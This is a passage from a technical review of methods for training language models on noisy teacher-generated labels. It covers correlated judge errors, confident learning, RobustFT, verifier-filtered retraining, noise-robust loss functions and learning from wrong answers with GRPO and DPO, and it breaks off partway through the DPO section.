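Suppose the teacher and the second model are each right on 70% of such questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 3%, so 5.8% of the kept labels would be wrong. Now suppose the same questions tend to defeat both models, so that they are both wrong on 18% of the questions, and that they then agree 60% of the time. They give the same wrong answer on 10.8% of the questions and are both right on 58%, which makes 15.7% of the kept labels wrong. (The 18% is invented for the example.)

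Kim and colleagues observed the effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also underestimated models stronger than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A filter built this way keeps the errors that a weak teacher shares with the judge and discards a strong teacher's correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

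Choosing a second model from another company reduces the overlap in errors somewhat, but does not guarantee that the two models will make different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Larger panels of judges have the same weakness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that pick the better of two replies. Its ten main judges were five small open models, each used with two prompts, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

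More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong on about 5% of the pairs instead of 0.64%, so if one accepts a wrong label, the other probably will too.

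Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with the small open models, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9 and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, three frontier judges alone reached 93.3% on the same pairs, so adding judges with independent errors is of limited use when they make many more errors.

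Hossain and colleagues also tried ranking examples by a score that gives less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make mistakes on the same examples. Estimating which judges do this requires a small set of trusted labels. The researchers used 100 human-labelled examples to choose a voting rule for each of eight factuality datasets, and the procedure selected a simple majority vote every time. Trusted examples may therefore be more useful for measuring the remaining error rate than for designing a complicated voting rule.

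Another check looks for contradictions. If a model's outputs include both a claim and its negation, one of them must be wrong, and a builder can discover this without knowing which. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this check can't detect a shared error that is internally consistent. Detecting it requires information from outside the models.

### Confident learning

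When labels come from a short list of categories, a builder can look for errors with a classifier trained on the noisy labels. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) starts by splitting the data into parts. It trains a model on all but one part, predicts the labels of the part left out, and repeats until every example has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. Otherwise, a model that had memorised a wrong label would give it a high probability and hide the error.

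The method then calculates a threshold for each category, which is the average probability the model gives to that category on the examples labelled with it:

tⱼ = average of p(j | x) over the examples x labelled j

If an example labelled i has a probability of at least the threshold tⱼ for another category j, the method counts it as probably belonging to j. If several categories reach their thresholds, it chooses the most probable one.

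Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for housing notes and 0.5 for transport notes. The model gives a note labelled "housing" a probability of 0.40 for housing and 0.55 for transport. Only transport passes its threshold, so the method flags the note as a transport note mislabelled as housing. The model gives another note, labelled "transport", 0.6 for housing and 0.4 for transport. Housing is likelier, but 0.6 is below the housing threshold, so the method doesn't flag the note. Separate thresholds prevent the method from flagging too many examples as belonging to a category the model is overconfident about.

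These counts fill a table with the given labels as rows and the probable true labels as columns. Scaling each row to match the number of examples with that label gives an estimate of how often each category is mistaken for each of the others. The builder removes the likely errors and trains a new model on the rest, giving extra weight to categories that lost many examples. In ImageNet, a large photo collection, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". Removing likely errors moderately improved image classifiers' accuracy.

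Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is reasonable when people confuse leopards with jaguars, but less so for a teacher model that errs on particular kinds of input. On the Hausa and Yorùbá news articles, a classifier would learn the keyword rule behind the "Africa" labels and give the wrong label a high probability even on articles it had never seen, so the method would not flag those labels. The method also needs a fixed list of categories, so it can't be used on most written answers.

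### Replacing wrong labels

Deleting an example because its label is suspect also discards the question. Luo and colleagues designed RobustFT to keep some of these questions by giving them new labels. The method has three stages and uses the same model that will be fine-tuned.

In the first stage, detection, the model answers each question directly, then again with several rounds of reasoning and self-criticism. An example counts as clean if both answers are consistent with the label, and as suspect otherwise.

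Next, to correct the label of each suspect question, the system adds a few of the most similar clean questions and their answers to the prompt. The model answers the suspect question again with these examples, then reviews this answer alongside the one from the reasoning step and writes a new label.

In the selection stage, the system measures the model's confidence in each guided answer by the average negative log probability of its tokens. It keeps the more confident half of the relabelled examples and fine-tunes the model on these and the clean examples.

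The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Own answers" is a simpler method that the researchers call SelfLabel. Its scores don't change with the noise rate, apparently because it ignores the given labels and trains the model on its own answers.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning, 70% noise | RobustFT, 70% noise | RobustFT, 30% noise | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
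| MMLU | 65.3 | 37.3 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| ARC | 82.7 | 47.5 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 32.8 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 71.8 |
| DROP | 87.2 | 66.4 | 87.9 | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 34.9 | 76.2 | 84.4 | 82.8 |

RobustFT prevented nearly all the damage from 70% noise, and this accounts for most of its advantage over plain fine-tuning. It gained only 0.7 to 3.0 points over the model before fine-tuning. On FPB, a financial news test, training on the model's own answers worked better than RobustFT at 70% noise. (A second table in the paper gives RobustFT's score there as 73.2, which is below the untuned model's.) At 30% noise, with more correct labels to learn from, RobustFT gained 2.2 to 8.9 points.

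The detection and selection steps matter most. At 70% noise, the MMLU score fell from 67.6 to 64.9 without the consistency check and to 64.6 without the final selection, both slightly below the untuned model's score. Removing the review step lowered the score by only half a point. Another method in the comparison, which only asks the model to pick out good examples, scored 44.0.

The experiment probably makes detection look easier than it would be on a teacher's real mistakes. Its errors were added artificially, so a wrong label would seldom match the student's own wrong answer. If the teacher and student share a misconception, the wrong label matches the student's answer and the example counts as clean. That example can then guide the relabelling of similar questions. Detection also treats correct labels as suspect when the student can't solve the question, though these labels could teach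 it the most.

Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to repair faulty questions and answers, and human judges found that both models corrected more of them when told the type of error. In practice, another model would have to identify the type, and o3, the most accurate at classifying faulty answers, did so in only about 64% of cases.

### Several rounds of generation and training

Developers can train a model on filtered data, use it to generate more data, filter that, and train again. Without a filter, errors can build up from round to round until the model deteriorates badly, which researchers call model collapse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed how filtering with an imperfect verifier affects this process, using linear regression because it allows exact proofs.

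The task is to estimate the coefficients θ* in

y = xᵀθ* + random noise

The first estimate comes from a small set of real data by least squares, which is the maximum-likelihood method if the noise follows a normal distribution. In each round, the current estimate generates new values of y, the verifier accepts or rejects each point, and the next estimate uses only the accepted points. The verifier has its own belief about the coefficients, θc, and accepts a point when

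|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

The model accepts values close to its own predictions. A smaller r makes it stricter, and σc accounts for the noise.

The first estimate is based on few real examples, so part of its error is due to chance. Rejecting points that conflict with θc moves the next estimate part of the way towards θc, whichever side of θc the first estimate was on. This reduces the effect of chance but adds a bias if θc is wrong. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, so one round helps if it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. With an unbiased verifier and enough accepted points, one round always helps.

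Later rounds keep pulling in the same direction. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance to θc after k rounds is at most

ρ²ᵏ · (initial expected squared distance) + sampling noise

where ρ is below 1. The sampling noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The estimate therefore ends up at θc, the verifier's belief, even if θ* is somewhere else. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

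For example, suppose the true value of a number is 10, the verifier's value is 10.5, the first estimate is 9, and each round halves the distance to 10.5. Ignoring sampling noise, the estimates are 9, 9.75, 10.125, 10.31 and 10.41. The error falls from 1 to 0.25 and then to 0.125, but then rises to 0.31 and 0.41 as it approaches 0.5, so it would have been best to stop after two rounds. An estimate that started at 12 would never pass the true value, so its error would fall steadily toward 0.5.

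One round of filtering can't fully correct the estimate, even with a perfect verifier and unlimited data, because the filter can only select among points generated from the current, faulty estimate.

Experiments with neural networks showed a similar pattern. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds, each time keeping the 10% of its images that a second network rated most realistic. The best version scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Most of the improvement came early. Quality collapsed without filtering, and it levelled off early or got worse when weaker networks rated the images.

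The best verifier had trained on the 60,000 real images, so it had far more information about digits than the generator's 500 examples contained. That information reached the generator only through the verifier's choice of which images to keep. In a test on news summaries, the verifier selected the ones that shared the most words with human-written references. Scores again rose early and then levelled off over 15 rounds, while retraining without filtering brought no meaningful gain.

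The proof covers linear regression with a single true answer, and a language model has no single θc. But the same mechanism should apply when a builder uses the same model judge in every round. If that judge accepts a particular misconception and rejects the correct view, each round will make the misconception more common in the training data. The acceptance rate will also rise, because the student is learning to write what the judge accepts. Only a test with independently checked answers can show whether accuracy is still improving.

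Having the student judge its own answers adds no outside knowledge. In the reinforcement-learning studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, models that graded themselves could improve on small datasets but collapsed in large-scale training. A small amount of outside verification closed most of the gap between self-grading and training with reliable answers.

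## Loss functions that resist wrong labels

Filtering removes some answers before training. Another option is to keep all the answers and change the loss, so that labels to which the student assigns low probability affect its training less.

Cross-entropy pushes up the score of a label with probability p by 1 − p, so it pushes hardest on the least plausible labels. Using 1 − p as the loss instead multiplies this push by p, making it p(1 − p). The push then falls from 0.99 to 0.0099 for a label with probability 0.01, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for a label with probability 0.9.

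In the earlier example of 100 similar questions with ten wrong labels, cross-entropy stops improving the general rule once the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. With the loss 1 − p, each label pushes with a strength of 0.09 at that point. The 90 right labels outweigh the ten wrong ones by 8.1 to 0.9, so the general rule keeps improving, and the wrong labels push less as their probability falls.

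A correct label that the student assigns a probability of 0.01 also gets a push of only 0.0099, because the push depends on the label's probability and not on whether the label is right. A student trained with this loss is therefore slow to learn anything it considers unlikely at the start.

### Between cross-entropy and a majority vote

The two losses also lead to different final probabilities. On the question with 70% of its labels A and 30% B, the average of the loss 1 − p is

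0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p

where p is the probability of A. This is lowest at p = 1, so the student ends up giving A all of the probability, whereas cross-entropy would give it 0.7. If A is right, sampling no longer brings back the teacher's errors. If A is a mistake that the teacher repeats, the student goes from being wrong 70% of the time to being wrong every time.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a compromise:

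(1 − p^α) / α

They write the exponent as q and choose it between 0 and 1. As α approaches 0, the formula turns into cross-entropy, and at α = 1 it is the loss 1 − p. The push on the label's score is p^α(1 − p):

| Label's probability | Cross-entropy | α = 0.7 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.035 |

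With unlimited data and α below 1, this loss is lowest when qⱼ · pⱼ^(α−1) is the same for every answer j, where qⱼ is the answer's share of the labels. The probability pⱼ is then proportional to qⱼ^(1/(1−α)). Sampling a cross-entropy student at temperature 1 − α has exactly the same effect. At α = 0.7, the 70–30 split becomes 94–6.

Lowering the sampling temperature therefore achieves everything that generalised cross-entropy does on a question with many labels. Generalised cross-entropy may have an advantage on questions with a single label, where it can slow the memorisation of errors.

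### The proof for random noise

In classification, the loss 1 − p is known as mean absolute error, apart from a factor of two. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that random noise doesn't change which model is best under this loss.

Their proof depends on a property they call symmetry. If we add up the loss 1 − pⱼ over all K possible labels, the total is K − 1, whatever the model predicts. Let L be the model's loss on the right answer. The losses on the wrong answers then add up to K − 1 − L, and random noise picks each of them equally often, so the average loss on noisy labels is

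(1 − η)L + (η/(K − 1)) · (K − 1 − L) = η + (1 − Kη/(K − 1)) · L

The first term is the same for every model, and the bracket is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. Noise therefore shifts and shrinks every model's loss without changing how the models rank. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric. The sum of its losses over all labels is smallest when the probabilities are equal, so random errors pull the student towards equal probabilities.

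The proof also covers models with limited flexibility, for which random noise can ruin training with cross-entropy. It doesn't guarantee that the model with the lowest loss is a good one.

Ghosh and colleagues set stricter conditions for other kinds of noise. If the noise rate varies between questions, or the errors are class-dependent, the model must be able to reach zero loss on clean labels. For class-dependent noise, each right answer must also appear as a label more often than any particular wrong one. A teacher that usually gives the same wrong answer to a question breaks this condition.

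In their experiments, they changed training labels at random and tested on clean ones, averaging six runs:

| Data | Cross-entropy, clean | Absolute error, clean | Cross-entropy, 60% noise | Absolute error, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 99.2% | 58.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 78.1% | 78.1% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 80.1% | 78.9% | 64.4% | 73.2% |
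| Reuters news, 50 topics | 91.3% | 87.3% | 79.1% | 86.4% |

The proof assumes unlimited data and a training process that finds the best model, so the drop on CIFAR-10 doesn't contradict it. With limited data, noise can multiply the error from having too few examples by 1/(1 − Kη/(K − 1)). For ten categories (K = 10) and 60% noise (η = 0.6), this factor is three.

The Reuters result shows that the loss can also reduce accuracy on clean labels. Zhang and Sabuncu found a more extreme case on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photo. With clean labels, mean absolute error reached 38.29% accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. An untrained network gives each category a probability of about 0.01. Once training has raised the probability of some photos' labels to 0.5, the gradients from those photos are about 25 times as large as the gradients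 from photos still at 0.01, so the network learns little from the difficult photos.

A smaller exponent makes training easier but weakens the protection. With ten categories and 40% random noise, Zhang and Sabuncu's bound implies that training on the noisy labels can raise the loss on clean labels by at most 0.11 at α = 0.7, where the largest possible loss is 1.43. At α = 0.1 the bound is 5.6 out of a possible 10, which guarantees very little.

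They also tried a stricter version in which labels with a probability below 0.5 contribute no gradient. This would discard nearly every example at the start of training, so the method begins with all of them and drops the implausible ones later, updating the selection as training continues. More recently, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for turning an ordinary loss into a symmetric one.

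### Correcting for known noise rates

A builder who knows the noise rates doesn't have to guess from a label's plausibility whether it is wrong. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two corrections for class-dependent noise, both of which use a transition matrix T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example with right answer i receives label j.

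Forward correction applies the noise to the student's predictions before comparing them with the label j:

loss = −log Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ pᵢ

In the earlier transport example, 20% of the transport cases get a housing label and no other labels are wrong, so transport's true share of 55% becomes 44% of the labels. A student that gives transport a probability of 0.55 now predicts the observed 44%, so training settles on 0.55 instead of 0.44.

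Backward correction leaves the predictions alone and combines the losses, using the inverse of T. In the same example, a housing label gets its ordinary loss, L_H. A transport label gets 1.25 L_T − 0.25 L_H, where L_T is the ordinary loss for transport. For a note that really is about transport, the average is

0.8(1.25 L_T − 0.25 L_H) + 0.2 L_H = L_T

This is the loss on a clean label. The correction works for any prediction, whereas forward correction only guarantees the right minimum. But as the student becomes certain of a transport label, L_H grows without limit, and because of the minus sign, the corrected loss can fall without limit. Forward correction gave better results in the experiments by Patrini and colleagues.

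Both corrections need an invertible matrix, so neither works when two right answers receive the same labels in the same proportions. The two answers then can't be told apart from their labels.

Patrini and colleagues can estimate T without verified labels. They train a network on the noisy data, find an input that almost certainly belongs to category i, and use the network's probabilities for that input to estimate row i of the matrix. This works if every category has such an input, the noise depends only on the category, and the network has learned the probabilities of the noisy labels accurately. They found that estimating T was the main obstacle to near-perfect results. The method would also fail on the "Africa" labels, because the keyword rule that produced them would appear to make no mistakes on the articles the network is surest about.

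Zhang and Sabuncu point out another weakness of forward correction. If a network can memorise its training set, and each label comes most often from its own category, the corrected loss on any single example is lowest when the network gives the noisy label a probability of 1, as it is with plain cross-entropy. The correction helps a student that averages over similar examples, but does not stop it from memorising them.

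### Losses for whole written answers

Builders can drop or discount suspicious written answers, even though they can't write down a transition matrix for them. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), Kang and Hashimoto first train on all the data, then leave out the fixed fraction of examples with the highest loss. On a summarisation task, this method scored 23.2 for word overlap with reference summaries, compared with 22.8 for two methods that restrict sampling to likelier words. On another text-generation task, a similar measure rose from 0.64 to 0.72. The exact fraction made little difference to these scores. The true benefit may be larger, because imitating the references raises a model's overlap score even where they contain invented claims.

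Total loss grows with an answer's length, so truncation by total loss can drop a long correct answer before a short wrong one. In the earlier example, the Alpaca answer with the wrong average had a total loss of about 4.7. A correct answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total loss of 5.1 and would be dropped first. Dividing by the number of tokens fixes the ranking here, giving 0.28 for the wrong answer and 0.05 for the correct one, but it also makes a single wrong token harder to notice in a long answer.

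Truncation also relies on wrong answers having high losses. On the Hausa news articles, the losses of right and wrong labels overlapped heavily, so truncation would remove many right labels.

Jensen, Jordahn and Andersen (2023), in *Neural machine translation for automated feedback on children's early-stage writing*, compare each label with what a model would expect without seeing the input. They trained a model to turn children's spelling into standard spelling, using texts that teachers had typed next to the children's own. In about a quarter of the pairs, the two texts were unrelated, as when a child's "norah loves peas!" was paired with the teacher's "Elephants are big."

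Their likelihood treats each label y as either an answer to the input x or an unrelated piece of text:

(1 − λ) · p(y | x) + λ · p(y)

Here λ is the assumed share of unrelated labels, set to 0.25, and p(y) comes from a simple language model that does not take x as input. This is still maximum likelihood, but with a model of the data that allows for errors.

Differentiating the logarithm shows that each example gets its usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

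w = (1 − λ) p(y | x) / [(1 − λ) p(y | x) + λ p(y)]

which is the probability that the label belongs to the input. Suppose a sentence has a probability of one in 10,000 under the simple language model. If the input raises this to one in 1,000, w is 0.97 and the example counts almost fully. If the input lowers it to one in a million, w is 0.03. A rare but correct sentence can therefore keep its weight, which the loss 1 − p doesn't allow.

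The method reduced the average number of character edits needed to correct the output only slightly, from 3.23 to 3.11, with a standard error of 0.14 on each figure. It also helps only with wrong answers that are unrelated to the question. If a teacher model wrongly gives 12.67 as the average of 10, 12 and 15, that answer is still much more likely with the question than without it, so it gets nearly full weight.

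### The loss 1 − p in language model fine-tuning

The family (1 − p^α)/α reappears in the work of Li and colleagues, who apply it to each token when fine-tuning language models. They argue that a pretrained model already knows a lot about some tasks, so tokens it finds very unlikely may do more harm than good there. In mathematics, they trained models on 67,000 solutions from NuminaMath. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

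| Model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | Loss 1 − p | Cross-entropy without tokens below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

The last column shows that the gain comes from ignoring low-probability tokens. Cross-entropy works about as well as the loss 1 − p once training skips tokens the model gives a probability below 0.2. In another test, training on only the most likely 10% of tokens gave the best results.

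In medicine, where the models assigned lower probability to the training answers, the two losses performed about equally. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.2 with cross-entropy and 45.9 with the loss 1 − p, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 33.6 and 33.8. On puzzles built from keyboard characters, which the models could hardly solve beforehand, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after training with cross-entropy and none with the loss 1 − p. Cross-entropy also did better on questions in seven languages with little training data, such as Wolof and Zulu. The loss 1 − p did worse on the puzzles and in these languages because it gives little weight to labels the model rates as improbable, even when they are correct.

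Li and colleagues suggest choosing the loss based on the average probability the model gives to the training answers before training. Model size also matters. In judged comparisons of general instruction-following, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained with the loss 1 − p won 41% of the time against the same model trained with cross-entropy, while the 14-billion-parameter version won 57.5%.

Yu and colleagues found that the choice also depends on the length and style of the solutions. They compared the two losses on short solutions from NuminaMath (426 tokens on average), medium ones by Qwen3-4B (1,337 tokens), and long ones by the same teacher in "thinking" mode (9,062 tokens). Each cell gives the average mathematics score with cross-entropy, then with the loss 1 − p:

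| Student | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

The short solutions reproduce the advantage that Li and colleagues reported. It almost disappears on the medium ones and reverses on the long ones.

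Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the turning points in long traces, where the teacher writes "wait" or "alternatively" and tries something else. The student gives these tokens low probability, so training with the loss 1 − p barely raises it, and the student may never learn when to change course or stop. After training on long traces with this loss, Qwen2.5-7B wrote answers of about 29,000 tokens on average, twice as long as with cross-entropy. But Qwen3-4B wrote answers half as long as with cross-entropy and still lost five points, so a failure to stop can't be the whole explanation.

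The three datasets differ in more than length. The short solutions come from a different source than the others, and the students trained on them for one pass instead of three. The researchers also used the same training settings for both losses instead of tuning them for each. The comparison between medium and long solutions, where the result reverses, is cleaner because the same model wrote both.

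For someone training a model, the data may matter more than the loss function. Every student model in the table did better when trained with cross-entropy on medium-length solutions than with the loss 1 − p on short ones.

### How much of the gain comes from resisting errors

Yu and colleagues trained students with both losses on solutions with right answers and on solutions with wrong ones, which allows a direct test of whether the loss 1 − p works by resisting errors. If it does, it should help much more on the wrong solutions. Averaged over four students, it added 1.6 points on the right solutions and 1.8 on the wrong ones.

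The large gains in mathematics are also hard to attribute to resisting wrong answers, because NuminaMath seems to contain few. The audit in *RV-Syn* implied an error rate of about zero after allowing for the judge's mistakes. Most of the tokens to which the models assigned low probability were probably acceptable choices of wording or method.

The sampling temperature may account for part of the gain. Li and colleagues tested mathematics at temperature 1, where a small chance of a bad token at each step adds up over a long solution. The loss 1 − p concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, much as a lower temperature does. The loss had no clear advantage on the medical and puzzle tests, which used temperature 0.

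Yu and colleagues' results, also measured at temperature 1, fit this account. On medium solutions with right answers, the loss 1 − p raised the average accuracy of the four students from 34.4% to 36.0%, but the share of problems they solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 64.0% to 60.5%. The students had become more consistent without being able to solve more problems. Testing the cross-entropy students at a lower temperature would show how much of the difference in accuracy remains.

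Li and colleagues do have one experiment with deliberate label noise. They fine-tuned two models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with the original labels and with some labels changed:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean: cross-entropy / 1 − p | Noisy: cross-entropy / 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 95.0 / 93.4 | 27.0 / 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 91.0 / 86.2 | 27.2 / 85.0 |

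The loss clearly protected the models from wrong labels here, but the result isn't evidence that it is needed at ordinary error rates. The paper describes the noise as small and gives no rate, and a small amount of random noise shouldn't make cross-entropy collapse. A student that matched its labels and answered by sampling would score 27% only if 73% of the labels were wrong. Khan and Misri's model lost fewer than nine points at 40% random noise.

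In the same paper, Li and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the loss 1 − p reduces a strong model's error rate faster than cross-entropy at the start of training if enough of the labels are wrong. With no wrong labels, cross-entropy reduces it faster. But the proof assumes a single right token at each position, which isn't true of written solutions.

### Losses matched to the teacher's mistakes

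Most of these tests use artificial errors or data with few errors. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) used labels with real mistakes made by large language models. Two of these models marked names in four datasets, such as people and places in news or chemicals in medical texts. For each dataset, the researchers chose three sets of the models' labels and trained a smaller model, DistilBERT, on them.

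Their losses ignore some of the labels that the student disagrees with, using the student's confidence to decide which. Each version of the loss looks for a different mistake. One considers only words that the teacher left unmarked and the student takes for names. Another considers only words that the teacher marked as names and the student labels differently. The scores below are F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly marked names:

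| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Any disagreement | Missed names | Wrongly marked names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 69.3 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| NoiseBench | 73.7 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes | 58.7 | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Wikigold | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

Generalised cross-entropy did no better than cross-entropy, despite its good results on random noise. A likely reason is that a student learns a teacher's consistent errors early. It then gives those wrong labels a high probability, so a loss that discounts improbable labels doesn't reduce their influence.

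A loss that treated all disagreements alike did worse than cross-entropy on three of the four datasets. Most words aren't names, so the student's confidence means something different for words marked as names than for unmarked words, and a single confidence threshold removes too many correct labels.

In nine of the twelve label sets, the best loss was one aimed at the teacher's most common kind of mistake. The largest gain, from 60.2 to 64.8, came from a loss aimed at words wrongly marked as names, on a set where those made up 64% of the errors. These gains are good evidence that the losses resist wrong labels, because which loss helped most depended on the kind of error.

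The gains are also modest. In the paper's comparison of clean and model-written labels, the errors lowered scores by between 9 and 17 points, and the best loss for each dataset recovered between 0.8 and 2.0 points. That range is optimistic for a builder, who can't use clean test scores to pick the best loss. Using the version for missed names on every dataset would have gained about 0.7 points on average.

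When Merdjanovska and colleagues used the correct labels to find every wrong one and remove it from the loss, the student did almost as well as with clean data. The difficulty is therefore in finding the errors. Choosing the right loss requires knowing which mistakes the teacher makes most often, which a builder can measure only with some verified labels.

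## Learning from answers known to be wrong

Maximum-likelihood training lowers its loss only by raising the probability of the labels, so it has no way to mark an answer as one to avoid. If a dataset builder discovers that 12.67 is the wrong average, they can delete the example, which teaches the student nothing about 12.67, or change the label to 12.33. Training on the new label lowers the probability of 12.67, but no more than that of any other wrong answer that was equally probable.

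Reversing the sign of the loss on wrong answers is unstable. The downward push on a wrong answer's score is then 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. This push grows as p falls, and the loss can fall without limit. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the student generates the answers it trains on. As a wrong answer becomes rarer in the student's output, the student also trains against it less often.

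### From accepted samples to negative examples

In reinforcement learning, the student samples an answer y to a question x, a verifier gives it a reward r(y), and training raises the average reward. The slope of that average is

Σ_y p(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

where ∇ means the slope with respect to the student's parameters. Because this is an average over the student's own answers, we can estimate it by sampling a few. A training step in this direction is a policy-gradient step.

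If accepted answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the rejected answers drop out of the policy-gradient sum. Each accepted answer contributes ∇ log p, just as it does in maximum-likelihood training. The first step of fine-tuning a student on its own accepted samples is therefore a policy-gradient step. After that the methods differ, because fine-tuning keeps using the old samples while the policy gradient needs new ones from the updated student.

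Subtracting a baseline from every reward turns the rejected answers into negative examples. With a baseline of 0.25, an accepted answer's weight falls from 1 to 0.75 and a rejected answer's from 0 to −0.25, so training lowers the rejected answer's probability. The average update stays the same, because ∇ log p averages to zero over the student's own samples, but each update depends less on which answers the student drew.

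Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as its baseline. Each answer's weight is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every weight is zero and the question has no effect.

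Since the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, removing it should matter little when the student keeps drawing new samples. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with four variants of GRPO, one without a baseline. The variants' average accuracies ranged only from 49.7% to 53.7%.

Sampling only once gives a very different result. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) used counting problems with an exact verifier and drew 192 answers per question from Qwen3-4B-Base. Fine-tuning on the correct answers hardly changed the model's accuracy, which went from 67.3% to between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the set of questions. GRPO reached between 74.3% and 78.8% on the same questions, even though Chaudhry tuned only the fine-tuning runs. Three rounds of fine-tuning with new samples closed about 30% of a 10.9-point gap with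 GRPO. GRPO drew new samples 300 times, so the rest of the gap could come from fresher samples, negative examples or both.

### Contrasting right and wrong solutions

An earlier study, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024), found a large benefit from wrong solutions without running full reinforcement learning. The researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems modelled on GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions, and assumed the solutions were right. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on growing amounts of this data. According to their fitted curves, doubling the data cut the error rate by only about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

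They then had the fine-tuned student write 100 solutions to each problem and kept up to four different ones with the right final answer. Training DeepSeek-Math-7B on these worked as well as doubling the number of problems with teacher-written solutions. Training on even one self-written solution per problem worked better than training on the teacher's, probably because the student can fit its own style more easily.

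Training a model on more of its own solutions to the same problems stopped improving accuracy, and on GSM8K eventually reduced it. Setlur and colleagues blame faulty steps in solutions that still reach the right answer. When they inserted more such steps, the model trained on the altered solutions was less accurate than the model that had written the solutions.

To use the wrong solutions as well, they turned to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss for pairs of answers. For a right solution y⁺ and a wrong one y⁻, the loss is

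−log sigmoid(β · [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here p₀ is the model before this stage of training, β is a fixed constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss makes the right solution more probable relative to the wrong one.

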